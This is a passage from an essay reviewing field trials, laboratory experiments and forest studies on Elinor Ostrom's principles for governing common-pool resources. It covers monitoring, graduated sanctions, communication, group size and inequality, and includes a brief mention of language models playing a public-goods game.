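The Ugandan trial comes closest to directly testing the principle that scored highest in 2010. Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), in *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, worked in 110 villages that already met most of Ostrom's principles at least partly. The villages had clear boundaries, graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes. In three out of four, somebody checked the forest at least weekly, but these monitors were mostly outsiders. The villages lacked monitors who belonged to the community and answered to it. They were still losing the forest next to them faster than the national average.

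The researchers paid six residents in each of 60 villages to walk set paths into the forest every month and count cut trees, grazing animals and charcoal kilns. The monitors presented their findings at a village meeting and put up a poster. In these villages, 74 percent of households said that somebody had measured the forest, compared with 28 percent in the other villages, and more people came to meetings about the forest. But the estimated effect on forest use was less than a tenth of a standard deviation (the typical distance of a village from the average) and was not distinguishable from zero.

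Satellite images suggest one reason. In the monitored areas, villages with monitors each lost about 450 square metres less forest than the other villages, although this estimate is uncertain. But they each lost 12,600 square metres more in the less closely watched forest nearby, including forest next to neighbouring villages. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that fear of punishment led some villagers to cut trees where nobody was looking. That can hardly explain all of the extra loss, which was 28 times the amount saved. Still, the result shows that judging a commons only by what happens inside its boundaries, as most of the case studies had done, can miss damage elsewhere.

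It is unclear how far these trials count against Ostrom, because their monitoring developed differently from that in her cases. Her users devised their own monitoring, often over generations, and fitted it to rules they had also made. In the trials, researchers and aid organisations designed and funded the monitoring, then measured the results after 12 to 15 months. A disappointing result could mean that monitoring matters less than the case studies suggest, or only that outsiders cannot establish it in about a year. The second possibility is nearly as discouraging as the first for anyone hoping to use the principles as advice.

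### Better governance, worse pasture

A trial in northern Namibia ran for longer and tried to change much more. From 2010 to 2014, a programme funded by an American aid agency and the Namibian government encouraged cattle owners to combine their herds and move them around the pasture according to a shared plan, so the grass could recover. It helped communities set up committees to make the plans and check that people followed them. It also offered training, new water points and help selling cattle. Coppock, Crowley and colleagues (2022), in *Community-based rangeland management in Namibia improves resource governance*, divided the region into 38 zones and chose 19 at random for the programme.

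The programme succeeded in building institutions. When it ended, the index of collective action was 1.53 standard deviations higher in the chosen zones than in the others, and the index of community governance was 0.75 higher. Those are very large effects for a development programme. About half of the herd managers in the chosen zones planned their grazing with others, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Two years after the support ended, the gains had shrunk to 0.89 and 0.55 but were still substantial.

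The land did not improve and may have got worse. In the dry season two years after the programme, grasses and herbs covered about 17 percent of the ground in the chosen zones and 22 percent in the others. The researchers weighed and examined 20,000 cattle and found no significant gain in the herds' productivity. A year later, they found no significant gain in household finances either. Disputes had increased, partly over who could use the new water points and the grass that communities had set aside.

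Coppock and colleagues think the programme probably increased grazing where it was meant to reduce it. In the dry season, 56 percent of the sites in the chosen zones were heavily grazed, compared with 46 percent in the other zones. The number of cattle residents owned had not gone up, but 23 percent of herd owners in the chosen zones reported uninvited herds on their pasture in the past year, compared with 16 percent in the others. The new water and the ungrazed reserves had made these pastures more attractive to people who had not joined the programme, and the communities could not keep them out.

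This is what we would expect from Ostrom's first principle. It is a little too easy to explain any failure by finding a missing principle afterwards, but here the researchers had asked directly about the uninvited herds. Poor growing conditions are a rival explanation. The pasture is mostly annual grasses on badly degraded soil, and their growth depends heavily on rain, so even perfect management might not have shown results within a few years. That could explain why the land failed to improve, but not why it was more heavily grazed than the land next door. Coppock and colleagues suggest that covering every grazing area at once would have reduced the incursions by leaving fewer herds outside the scheme.

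## What do experiments show about talk and punishment?

In a laboratory, researchers can give strangers a shared resource and change one rule at a time, which nobody can do in a working village. From the late 1980s, Ostrom and the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner used this method at Indiana University to study promises and penalties. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are but words, meaning that people keep agreements only if someone can force them to. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested promises alone, penalties alone and the two together.

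### The game in numbers

Eight players receive tokens in each round and divide them between two markets. The first pays a fixed 5 cents per token. The second works like a fishery, in that every extra token lowers the return on all the others. If the players together invest X tokens in it, it pays out 23X − 0.25X² cents, which they share in proportion to what each put in. Each token therefore earns 23 − 0.25X cents.

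When the group puts X tokens in the shared resource, each token earns 18 − 0.25X cents more than it would in the safe market. The group's total gain is therefore 18X − 0.25X² cents, which peaks at 324 cents, or 40.5 per player, when X is 36. The gain falls to zero at 72 tokens, and beyond that the players would earn more by leaving the resource alone.

If seven players invest 8 tokens each, or 56 in total, and the eighth invests x, the eighth player gains x(18 − 0.25(56 + x)), or 4x − 0.25x² cents. This is highest at x = 8, so everyone investing 8 tokens is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain more by changing only their own investment. The group then invests 64 tokens and each player gains 16 cents, about 40 percent of what they could have gained.

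The optimum of 36 tokens, an average of 4.5 per player, is hard to sustain. If seven players invest that average and the eighth invests 20 tokens, the eighth gains about 102 cents instead of 40.5, while each of the others gains only about 23.

According to standard theory, repeating the game should not help if everyone knows it will end. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, because others have no later round in which to reward it. Restraint in the second-last round therefore won't be rewarded either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The theory thus predicts 8 tokens each in all of the 20 to 30 rounds.

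One version of the experiment gave each player 10 tokens and another gave each player 25. The equilibrium and the optimum are the same in both, but 25 tokens leave more room for overuse and a bigger reward for cheating. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1999) reports that groups that could not talk got 37 percent of the maximum gain with 10 tokens, close to the equilibrium prediction. With 25 tokens they got −3 percent, about what a group would get by investing 72 or 73 tokens every round.

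Individual players seldom invested the predicted 8 tokens. They increased their investment until returns fell sharply, cut back, and increased it again once returns recovered. Peter Deadman later ran a computer simulation in which artificial players followed similar simple rules of thumb, and it produced the same cycles and the same difference between the two versions. The human players overused the resource about as much as the theory predicted, or more, but apparently without doing the calculation the theory attributes to them.

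### Adding talk and fines

In the talking experiments, the players first completed ten rounds in silence. Before each later round, they left their terminals, sat facing one another and discussed what to do, then went back and chose in private. They learned the group's total after each round but not who had invested what. With 10 tokens to invest, they earned close to the maximum, and they invested more than agreed in only 19 of 368 decisions.

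The researchers tested fines only in the 25-token version, where cheating was more of a problem. Players could now see what each person had invested and pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from someone else. In theory, nobody will pay, because the punisher bears the whole fee while everyone shares the benefit of better behaviour. In a final set of experiments, groups met once to decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much to invest.

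| 25-token version | Share of the maximum gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No talk, no fines | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| Fines without talk | 39% | Improvement wiped out |
| One talk, then fines set by the researchers | 85% | 69% |
| One talk, group adopted its own fines | 93% | About 90% |
| One talk, group did not adopt fines | 56% | – |

In *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*, Schmitt, Swope and Walker report different figures for the Indiana talking experiments, 73 percent with repeated talk and 21 percent without in the 25-token version. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both accounts show much better results with talk than without it.

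The most striking result has the least data behind it. Only six groups had the chance to design their own fines, and four did. Their members broke the agreement 4 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in the two groups without fines. But the groups chose whether to adopt fines, so the four that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. All of these players had also taken part in the earlier experiments, so some of their success may be due to practice.

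### Why unenforceable promises work

Economists call promises of this kind "cheap talk". They expect it to help when people only need to coordinate. Two drivers who agree which side of the road to use, for example, have no reason to break the agreement. In a commons dilemma, however, each player has a reason to promise restraint and then take more while the others hold back.

Talking may have helped the players work out that investing 36 tokens in total was best, but that can't fully explain the results. The optimum was just as easy to find when players had 25 tokens each as when they had 10, yet the rate of broken promises rose from 5 percent to 13 percent. This suggests that the size of the temptation affected whether players kept their agreements.

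Ostrom thinks most of the players came with a norm that people should keep their word. When total investment exceeded what they had agreed, they were indignant, though they couldn't tell whom to blame. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such remarks often brought the culprit back into line. If enough people will hold back as long as others do, a promise is useful information, and the group's problem becomes one of assurance, like that of Runge's villagers. A few cheats can then do a lot of damage because they give everyone else a reason to stop holding back.

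*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen 2010) tested talk and punishment with a resource that grows back. Thirty-three groups of five people moved figures around a grid on a screen to collect tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens appeared next to existing ones, so nothing grew back once a group had emptied the grid. A group that left tokens to regrow could collect about 665 in four minutes, while one that took them as fast as it could would get few more than the 210 on the grid at the start. Groups that could neither talk nor punish emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so faster the second and third time.

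Some groups could exchange text messages before each period. They typically agreed to leave the tokens alone for a set time and then harvest. In Janssen's regression, groups that could talk harvested about 92 more tokens per period, from a base of about 298. Groups that had talked for three periods harvested almost as much in the next three, when they could no longer talk. Since the players typed their messages, the benefits of talk do not depend on being in the same room.

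### Why fines alone waste the gains

When one player pays 20 cents to fine another 80 cents, the group loses a dollar, which it recovers only if the fine leads to more restraint. In the Indiana experiments, players who had been fined sometimes retaliated against those who invested least, and so punished restraint, because they guessed that these players had fined them.

In Janssen's experiment, a player could give up one token to take two from someone else. When players couldn't talk, this option raised the harvest by about 4 tokens, too few to distinguish from zero. A player who lost two tokens couldn't tell whether the complaint was about speed, location or the amount taken. Players punished in silence behaved no differently afterwards, while those who could talk slowed down. But groups that had used punishment along with talk were less likely to keep cooperating once they lost both.

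Punishing the wrong people is a more serious problem in some places than in others. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter published results from experiments in 16 cities, in which players, mostly students, could contribute to a common fund and then pay to punish one another. In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, players mainly punished those who gave too little. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had given at least as much as the punisher, and cooperation suffered. Such punishment was more common in societies with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. Punishment seems to help only if people broadly agree on who deserves it.

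Punishment may still be useful without talk. Janssen notes that in similar experiments with a common fund, it paid for itself when the game had more rounds. Presumably most of the cost comes early, because after that the threat alone keeps most people in line. Real communities also punish differently from students at separate terminals. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles pointed out in 2010 that people in small societies usually gossip first, and act only when most of the group thinks the punishment is justified. They can then share the burden of punishing, and the offender knows what the offence was. The owners of the pastures at Törbel and the farmers of Valencia had used their meetings to settle what deserved punishment long before they fined anyone.

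### Villagers and fishers

Villagers who used local forests got broadly the same results as the American students when they played a version of the game. The Colombian economist Juan-Camilo Cárdenas took it to rural schoolhouses, where more than 200 villagers decided how much wood to harvest, and talking face to face helped them too.

In a second study, published in 2000, Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis compared talk with a rule from outside. People in ten villages first played ten rounds in silence. The researchers then let players in five of the villages talk, and in the other five announced a regulation that limited everyone to the amount that was best for the group. Under the regulation, each player had a 1 in 16 chance per round of being checked by an inspector, who would privately fine anyone over the limit. The villagers under the regulation took more from the forest than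 those who could talk.

The evidence that the regulation did harm comes from how the regulated villagers changed. In the silent rounds, they had held back more than self-interest would suggest. Under the regulation, their choices moved closer to pure self-interest, and the group was no better off. Economists call this crowding out, which means that an outside incentive weakens people's own willingness to cooperate. The comparison between the two halves of the villages does not by itself show that the regulation did harm, because only one half gained the chance to talk.

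The regulation was weak. Inspections were so rare that someone who cares only about money would obey only if the fine were more than 16 times the gain from cheating. The researchers chose this inspection rate because it is realistic for poor rural areas, so the result is a warning against rules that a government announces but barely enforces. It provides little evidence about strict enforcement and none about outside rules that users have asked for.

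The economists Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt tested whether people act outside the laboratory as they do inside it by studying fishers on a lake in north-eastern Brazil that was open to all. In a game with a common fund, 87 percent of the fishers contributed in the first round. When Fehr and Leibbrandt measured the fishers' nets, they found that those who had contributed more also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape and breed. Some other difference between the fishers might explain this correlation, but it makes the games hard to dismiss as artificial.

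In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play such a game, with a common fund and a choice of whether to join an institution that allowed sanctions. Some conventional models kept up a high level of cooperation, while models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often did badly. Newer models or different instructions may lead to different behavior, and neither result is evidence of how the companies that build the models would treat one another.

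### From eight students to firms and states

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In the 25-token version, reaching the optimum instead of the equilibrium was worth about 12 cents per player per round, or $2.50 to $3.70 over 20 to 30 rounds. With so little money at stake, people may well keep their promises just to have a clear conscience. Broken promises were already more common with 25 tokens than with 10, so there is little reason to assume that the same promises would survive if cheating were worth billions. But cooperation is also worth more when the stakes are higher, and the farmers who kept to their turns in Valencia risked their crops. High stakes therefore don't rule out restraint, but laboratory experiments can't show how much of it would remain.

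The players also had an unusually easy problem to solve. They were identical, they had tables showing what every choice would earn, and any cheating showed up in the total within minutes. Each round began with the resource fully restored, so a group could afford to make mistakes while it learned. Users of a real commons often disagree about how much it can bear, and they may not get a second attempt. (Unequal players raise further difficulties, which have their own literature.)

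Everyone who could use the resource was in the room. Schmitt and colleagues relaxed this condition by letting only six of the eight players talk. In one version, the other two players' choices were drawn at random. In two others, these outsiders were people in a separate room, and they took advantage when the six held back. Members of the talking group also cheated more, because they could blame the outsiders for a high total. Some groups anticipated these problems and struggled to reach an agreement.

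In the original game, an agreement among six players gains them little if two others stay outside it. Suppose the six agree on 4.5 tokens each, and each outsider responds with 15, the number that pays it best. The six then gain about 17 cents each, barely more than the 16 they would get with no agreement, while each outsider gains about 56. Even their best commitment, 6 tokens each, brings the six only 18 cents each. An agreement among most of the firms or states in a competition could fail in the same way, even if every member kept its word.

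Organisations also differ from the students, who could shame one another and each decided alone whether to keep a promise. A negotiator for a company or a government may feel just as bound by a promise, but others can overrule or replace that person. Ostrom accepted that the standard theory of self-interest predicts well where competition "thin[s] out" those who do not maximize their returns. Many markets work this way. If a firm that holds back loses its investors and customers to one that does not, it may not matter how many of its managers would keep their word.

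## Why do users keep rules and watch one another?

Farmers who agree on a water rule in spring may still want to break it in August, when the canal is low and their crops are drying out. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom therefore treated agreement as easy and set out to explain compliance. Her explanation starts from an idea the political scientist Margaret Levi developed to explain why people pay taxes.

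Most taxpayers pay without anyone forcing them, although the state can punish the evaders it catches. Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance. In her theory, taxpayers go on paying as long as they expect the government to keep its side of the bargain and other taxpayers to keep theirs, because nobody wants to be the "sucker" who pays while the neighbours cheat. Punishment therefore deters would-be evaders and assures everyone else that evasion is rare. Levi thought this conditional cooperation depended on coercion, whereas earlier theorists had treated it as an alternative to coercion.

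Levi's enforcer is normally a ruler, but in Ostrom's cases no outside authority was around often enough to enforce the rules from day to day, so the users did it themselves. In Ostrom's account, each user promises, roughly, to keep the rules except in a dire emergency, provided the others promise the same and act on it. Users therefore have a reason to watch one another, since they need to know whether it is safe to go on obeying. When someone is penalized for cheating, the offender is warned to stop and everyone else sees that cheats are punished.

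### How much cheating will users tolerate?

Many game theorists had explained lasting cooperation with a harsher conditional promise, the "grim trigger". Everyone cooperates until someone breaks the agreement, and then no one cooperates again. If Ostrom's two herders followed it, one who overgrazed would earn 11 instead of 10 this year, but 0 instead of 10 in every later year. This threat would deter even a herder who valued next year's income at only a tenth of this year's, without guards or fines.

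But the grim trigger also requires that everyone know what everyone else did, and that nobody ever break a rule. At Castellón, where about 200 water thefts were recorded a year, it would have ended cooperation within days. Ostrom found nobody using this strategy in any case she had read about or observed, including the fisheries and irrigation systems that her team coded.

Users tolerate some cheating, and how much depends on the circumstances. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka was breaking the rules of the commons, and almost everyone knew it, yet the commons survived. People crept out at night to cut trees larger than the rules allowed. According to Margaret McKean, they took only what they desperately needed, and inspectors who saw them kept quiet because they expected the trouble to pass. In the village of Shiwa, also in Japan, a severe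 drought made a single breach far more dangerous, because anyone who broke a dike could take a great deal of water from the others. Even the guards were tempted, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the drought ended.

Users' beliefs about the amount of cheating can matter as much as the actual amount. Suppose 5 out of 100 farmers always steal water, and the other 95 will keep the rule as long as no more than 10 steal. The system is stable. But if a rumour puts the number of thieves at 15, the 95 have a reason to start stealing too, and if they do, the real number will exceed 15. To prevent this, someone has to find out how many farmers are actually stealing.

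### Who does the watching?

Watching takes effort, and everyone shares the benefit. Suppose a farmer who patrols for a night loses sleep and work worth 5 units of water, and the patrol saves the canal's 100 users 20 units in total. The farmer's own share is 0.2 units, so a self-interested farmer won't patrol. Punishing a thief has the same problem, with the added risk of making an enemy.

In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom calls enforcing rules a third-level dilemma, after overuse (the first) and making rules against it (the second). All the long-lasting commons Ostrom studied had active monitoring, although a theory that users are too selfish to limit their own use should predict no rules and no guards. She concluded that monitoring must be less of a burden to the watcher than theorists had assumed, or benefit the watcher more, or both.

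Some rules let users watch one another with almost no extra effort. When farmers take turns at a canal, the one whose turn is ending would like more water, and the next would like to start early. Both are already at the gate, so each deters the other from cheating. *Successfully Governing the Commons* (Trawick 2001) describes a village in the Peruvian Andes whose irrigation rules are unusually fair and transparent, which gives people a strong incentive to obey them. Cox and colleagues explain that the farmers water one section of land completely before moving on to the next, which saves water and makes it easy to spot anyone taking water elsewhere.

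Forest users don't wait in a queue where they can watch one another, so they often hire guards, and then somebody has to watch the guards. In some places a guard keeps part of each fine, which rewards hard work but doesn't rule out corruption. If the fine is 10 and the guard keeps half, a bribe of 7 leaves both the guard and the thief better off than the fine would. Ostrom answers that users can dismiss a bad guard and that they keep watching both the guards and one another, so one lazy or corrupt guard does limited damage.

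Cox and colleagues describe two forests in the hills of Nepal where the guards' accountability to users seems to have mattered. At Jylachitti, every household contributed to the wages of two guards, and the users supervised them. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and the users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people at Dhulikhel were starting to take too much from the forest. But the municipality had also banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected. Even well-supervised guards might have struggled to enforce that rule, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of accountability.

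Watching can also benefit the watcher directly. A villager who catches a thief gains prestige, but Ostrom's more original point concerns the patrol that catches nobody. Theorists had counted such a patrol as wasted effort. For someone who will obey only if others do, it provides exactly the information they need. I think this argument is right

 as far as it goes, although a neighbour could get the same information for nothing by asking whoever went on patrol. It also applies only to conditional cooperators, since someone who means to steal regardless has no use for a compliance rate.

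People have a reason to guard a resource when they have a stake in it. Coleman and Steed (2009), in *Monitoring and sanctioning in the commons*, analysed 100 forests in 14 countries and found that local people's right to harvest some forest products was an important determinant of whether they monitored the forest and punished offenders.

### Why start with a small fine?

Suppose a villager on patrol catches a neighbour who has kept the rules for years but cut one tree after a bad harvest. The villager might be in the same position one day and would want some understanding. A small fine is enough to stop the cutting, and it puts the neighbour's reputation at stake because everyone will hear about it. Ostrom adds that it may reassure the neighbour that others who break the rule will probably be caught too. A large fine would risk losing the neighbour's goodwill. But the penalty has to rise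 for someone who keeps offending, because others may follow.

Graduated fines punish honest mistakes lightly, but they deter first thefts less than a large fixed fine would. Suppose stolen water is worth 10 to a farmer and the others detect half of all thefts. A fixed fine deters theft only if it is above 20, and a farmer who honestly misreads the schedule may have to pay it too. If the village instead charges 2 for a first offence and 40 for each later one, a first honest mistake costs at most 2. After a first fine, another theft brings an expected penalty of 20 for a gain of 10, so even a purely selfish farmer stops. Before the first fine, however, only reputation deters him, and on average the others will not catch him until his second theft.

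Two thefts per selfish farmer may be worth tolerating to keep everyone else loyal, but two is far too many if one theft can ruin the harvest, as in the drought at Shiwa. Graduated fines also work badly when detection is rare. If the others detect only one theft in sixteen, the selfish farmer steals sixteen times on average before paying even the small fine, and later fines have to exceed 160 to deter him. A harsh fixed fine would have to be just as large, and many farmers could not pay it. The village would then do better to improve its monitoring than to adjust its fines.

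Standard economic models of crime usually imply that penalties should stay flat or fall with repeated offences, so rising penalties need a justification. Van der Made (2019), in *Graduated Punishments in Public Good Games*, finds that rising penalties can be optimal when a planner sometimes fails to detect shirkers, does not know how much it costs each person to contribute, and has to pay for punishment. Endres and Rundshagen (2011), in *Escalating penalties*, reach a similar result for an authority that wants to keep offences below a tolerable level at the lowest social cost. In both models an authority imposes the penalties, so the results support the way Ostrom's penalties rise but do not explain why users would impose them.

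*Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning* (collective-action.info, 2023) summarises a laboratory study by Fijnanda van Klingeren and Vincent Buskens that also gives some support for the effectiveness of graduated penalties. The study compared graduated with strict penalties that players imposed on one another.

Some critics doubt that close communities need formal penalties. Cox and colleagues quote Frances Cleaver's research on water management in the Nkayi District of western Zimbabwe, where people preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus. The village that seemed to manage its water best also had flourishing churches, savings clubs and labour-sharing arrangements. Ostrom thought that reputation and shared norms were not enough over the long run, because otherwise the users in the long-lasting commons she studied would have avoided the expense of guards.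 The two views overlap, since losing neighbours' help at harvest is also a penalty, even if an informal one.

### Evidence from forests

In their full 2005 study, Gibson, Williams and Ostrom tested whether enforcement matters more than the other things that might hold a group together. They used data on how regularly 178 groups of forest users, in about a dozen countries, monitored their rules and punished offenders. The users themselves rated how the condition of their forest had changed. The table shows the share of groups with a favourable rating, excluding groups with missing data.

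| Type of group | Sporadic or no enforcement | Frequent enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few cooperative activities | 19 of 60 (32%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| Many cooperative activities | 6 of 28 (21%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Low dependence on the forest | 7 of 24 (29%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| High dependence on the forest | 17 of 61 (28%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| No formal organisation | 11 of 67 (16%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
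| Formal organisation | 14 of 25 (56%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |

Groups that frequently enforced their rules did better in every comparison. Once enforcement was taken into account, neither social capital (measured by cooperative activities) nor dependence on the forest made much difference.

Gibson and colleagues call enforcement a necessary condition for success, which is a stronger claim than their data support. More than a quarter of the groups with sporadic enforcement still gave their forest a favourable rating. Among groups with meetings and officials, the benefit of frequent enforcement was small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps meetings provide some of the assurance that patrols would otherwise provide. When the researchers included all the factors in one regression, they had complete data for only 71 groups, and no factor was statistically significant. They also acknowledge that a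 forest's condition may affect its rules, as well as the other way round.

Coleman (2009), in *Institutional factors affecting biophysical outcomes in forest management*, used data over time from 46 forests in six countries. Among forests with conservation policies, those where local people actively monitored and punished offenders tended to be in better condition. Forests whose users were allowed to harvest also tended to be in better condition. But community-managed forests did no better than government or private ones. Coleman concludes that communities can help protect a forest without being fully responsible for it. These findings fit Ostrom's account of monitoring but count against the view that community ownership itself protects forests.

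In Ostrom's theory, the monitors are conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, tested this with 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. They used a game with a common fund to measure the share of conditional cooperators in each group, then asked members how they monitored and compared the answers with the state of the forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and monitoring was a key way these members enforced cooperation.

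This is the most direct evidence for Ostrom's mechanism, because the researchers measured people's willingness to cooperate separately from their behaviour in the forest. But living with a well-run forest could itself teach people to trust their neighbours. Rustagi's follow-up, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, uses methods designed to account for earlier differences between groups and for how the groups formed. It finds that forest outcomes were best where groups had both formal rules and cooperative values, and worse where they had only one. The randomised trials of community monitoring supplied paid monitors but could not create those values, and their effects were modest and uneven.

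## How do group size, inequality and power matter?

Ostrom's cases had between 50 and 15,000 users, yet according to the best-known theory of collective action, large groups are unlikely to cooperate. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people will not act in their common interest unless their group is quite small, or unless they are coerced or specially rewarded.

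The canal patrol illustrates Olson's reasoning. A farmer who patrols loses 5 units of water but saves 20 for the users as a whole. If 100 users share the saving equally, the farmer gets back only 0.2 units, so patrolling isn't worthwhile. With three users, it is worthwhile because each one's share is almost 7 units. It can also be worthwhile in a large group if one member's share is big enough. If one of the 100 farmers receives 30 percent of the water, that farmer gets 6 of the 20 units saved and will patrol even if nobody else does. Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member has reason to provide the common benefit alone.

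### What changes as a group grows

Bargaining is also harder in a larger group, because more people have to agree on what the problem is and who should give up what. Monitoring is harder too, because members know less about one another. But a larger group can split the cost of guards among more people. A guard paid 600 a year costs each household 60 in a group of 10 households, but only 10 in a group of 60. In *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity*, part of a 1996 book for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, the economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau add that personal feuds probably do less damage when diluted in a larger group.

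Because these effects oppose each other, Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, proposed the working hypothesis that groups do better as they grow, up to a point, and then worse. Shui Yan Tang had found no link between the number of users and performance in irrigation systems with 7 to 300 users, and neither had Wai Fung Lam in Nepalese systems with up to 475. These findings count against Olson's simpler view that larger groups do worse, but not against Ostrom's hypothesis, because a test for a steady rise or fall can miss a rise followed by a fall.

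Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal (2001) found that medium-sized village forest councils in the Indian Himalaya were better at organising guards than small or large ones. Their explanation is that guarding is "lumpy", meaning that a village cannot hire a tenth of a guard. A very small village may therefore go without a guard, while a very large one has trouble collecting everyone's contribution.

The best evidence comes from the Wolong Nature Reserve in China, home to about a tenth of the world's wild giant pandas and some 4,900 people. In 2001 the reserve began paying households to protect the forest from illegal logging. It assigned parcels to about 1,100 households, in groups of 1 to 16. Households could not choose their parcel or their partners, so cooperative people could not seek one another out, as they may in other field studies. Each group decided how to patrol. If inspectors found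 illegal logging, every household in the group lost the same amount of pay, unless the group had reported the loggers.

In *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) found that households in groups of eight or nine patrolled the most, about nine days of work each per year. Forest cover also grew most where nine households shared a parcel, by about 16 percent from its 2001 level. Each additional household raised the probability that a member would do no patrolling by 15 percent. But it also strengthened the group's enforcement against such members by 10 percent, and strong enforcement cut free riding by about half. If the balance between these two effects shifts as a group grows, patrolling and forest growth peak at an intermediate group size.

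Yang and colleagues expect the best group size to depend on the setting rather than to be nine everywhere. Their study site had a well-funded authority that paid the groups and checked their work. The reserve also gave larger groups the more distant parcels and slightly higher pay, although middle-sized groups still did best when the researchers allowed for this. The two opposing effects of group size do carry over to other places.

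Elsewhere it is often unclear whether size affects success or success affects size. Amy Poteete and Ostrom (2004) raised this problem in a review of research on forest groups. A successful group may attract members and become more diverse, while a failing one may split into smaller groups of similar people. On some grazing land in Mexico, management by the whole community broke down and extended families formed their own grazing associations, which worked. A researcher who arrived afterwards would find small groups doing well but not see that they had formed because a large one failed.

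Large groups also seem to be better at some tasks than others. The Sehlabathebe Grazing Association in Lesotho covered eleven villages. According to Baland and Platteau, it was quite successful at keeping outsiders off the pasture, but much less so at making its members follow grazing rules. All members gain when outsiders are kept out, but each has to give something up when the group limits their herds.

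### Differences that divide users

Small groups may succeed partly because their members tend to be more alike. In *Heterogeneity is not necessarily bad*, from the same 1996 book, Baland and Platteau argue that the effect of inequality depends on what is unequal.

They regard conflicting interests as the worst case, especially when some users can easily leave. At Katsuura in Japan, fishers who caught mackerel with hook and line had learned from childhood not to take young fish. Industrial boats netted mackerel of every size and eventually depleted the stock along much of the coast. The companies could send their fleets to other waters or put their money into another business. The small-boat fishers could do neither, so they alone bore the long-term loss.

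Cultural differences do harm when they lead people to disagree about what the rules are and who may enforce them. In southern Burkina Faso, villagers complained that they could not control how migrants from the drier north used the land, because the migrants did not respect the local chiefs. But Ostrom notes that newcomers can learn and accept the existing rules, in which case their other customs make no difference.

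Farmers near the head of a canal can take water before it reaches anyone else. In Nepal, these farmers often left a fair share for those downstream because they needed their help to maintain the canal. Suppose a canal carries 100 units of water when everyone works on it, but only 50 when the upstream farmers work alone. The upstream farmers are better off taking 60 of the 100 units than all of the 50. If a permanent dam then delivers 100 units without anyone's labour, the downstream farmers lose their bargaining power, and the upstream farmers can take as much as they like. *Contracting and the Commons*, a book chapter that compares Ostrom's work with that of the economist Gary Libecap, recounts that something like this happened when the government improved some Nepalese canals. Upstream farmers diverted more water, and the system as a whole irrigated much less.

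Some Philippine irrigation communities avoid the problem by dividing the land into sections at different distances from the water and giving every shareholder a plot in each. Since everyone has land near the tail of the canal, nobody gains by letting the tail run dry.

Baland and Platteau argue that differences in wealth do the least harm, because a rich and a poor farmer can want the same thing from a canal. George Varughese and Ostrom found no relation between success and differences in wealth, location or culture among 18 groups of forest users in Nepal. With so few groups, however, they could have missed a small or moderate effect.

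### What a powerful user will and won't do

Robert Wade found a real version of Olson's privileged group in south India. The large landowners in the villages he studied had scattered plots, some far down the irrigation channels, and none was powerful enough to control all the land near the water. They could protect their own crops only by getting the whole system to work. They had enough at stake to bear much of the burden of organising it, and they dominated the village council. Many of the villagers who might have taken water out of turn ranked below them socially, and the wider order of caste and property restrained these villagers without the council having to act.

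Influence also substituted for patrolling at Wolong, where households with strong ties to local leaders patrolled 54 percent less than households with weak ties. Yang and colleagues think loggers avoided parcels that well-connected people were guarding. Favouritism seems less likely, because the officials who dealt with illegal logging came from outside the reserve, and the researchers knew of no case in which those officials had ignored it.

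But a powerful user provides only the order that suits him. In Mali, many herders had to sell their animals to traders and civil servants after the droughts of the 1970s. These absentee owners wanted their herds to graze anywhere, and some may have used their political influence to stop herders' associations from gaining legal rights to the land. *Determinants and impact of local institutions for common resource management*, a statistical comparison of villages, found large landowners heavily involved in practices that degraded the commons, especially where the products sold well. (The same study found that more populous villages were more likely to act collectively.)

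In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom explains when users will adopt a new rule. Each user compares the benefits they expect under the new and old rules. The gain has to exceed that user's share of the costs of negotiating the rule, of changing how they use the resource, and of monitoring and upkeep. The rule can pass if this holds for every member of a coalition large enough to decide. Depending on how the group makes decisions, that coalition may be everyone, a majority or a single chief.

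Suppose one large farmer gets 60 units of water from a badly run canal and nine small farmers get 2 each, for a total of 78. Better management would raise the total to 100. If a new rule gives all ten farmers 10 units, the small farmers gain 8 each but the large one loses 50, so the rule fails if it needs his consent. A rule that gives him 64 units and the others 4 each could pass because everyone would be better off. A dominant user can therefore block a fair rule but still support an efficient one.

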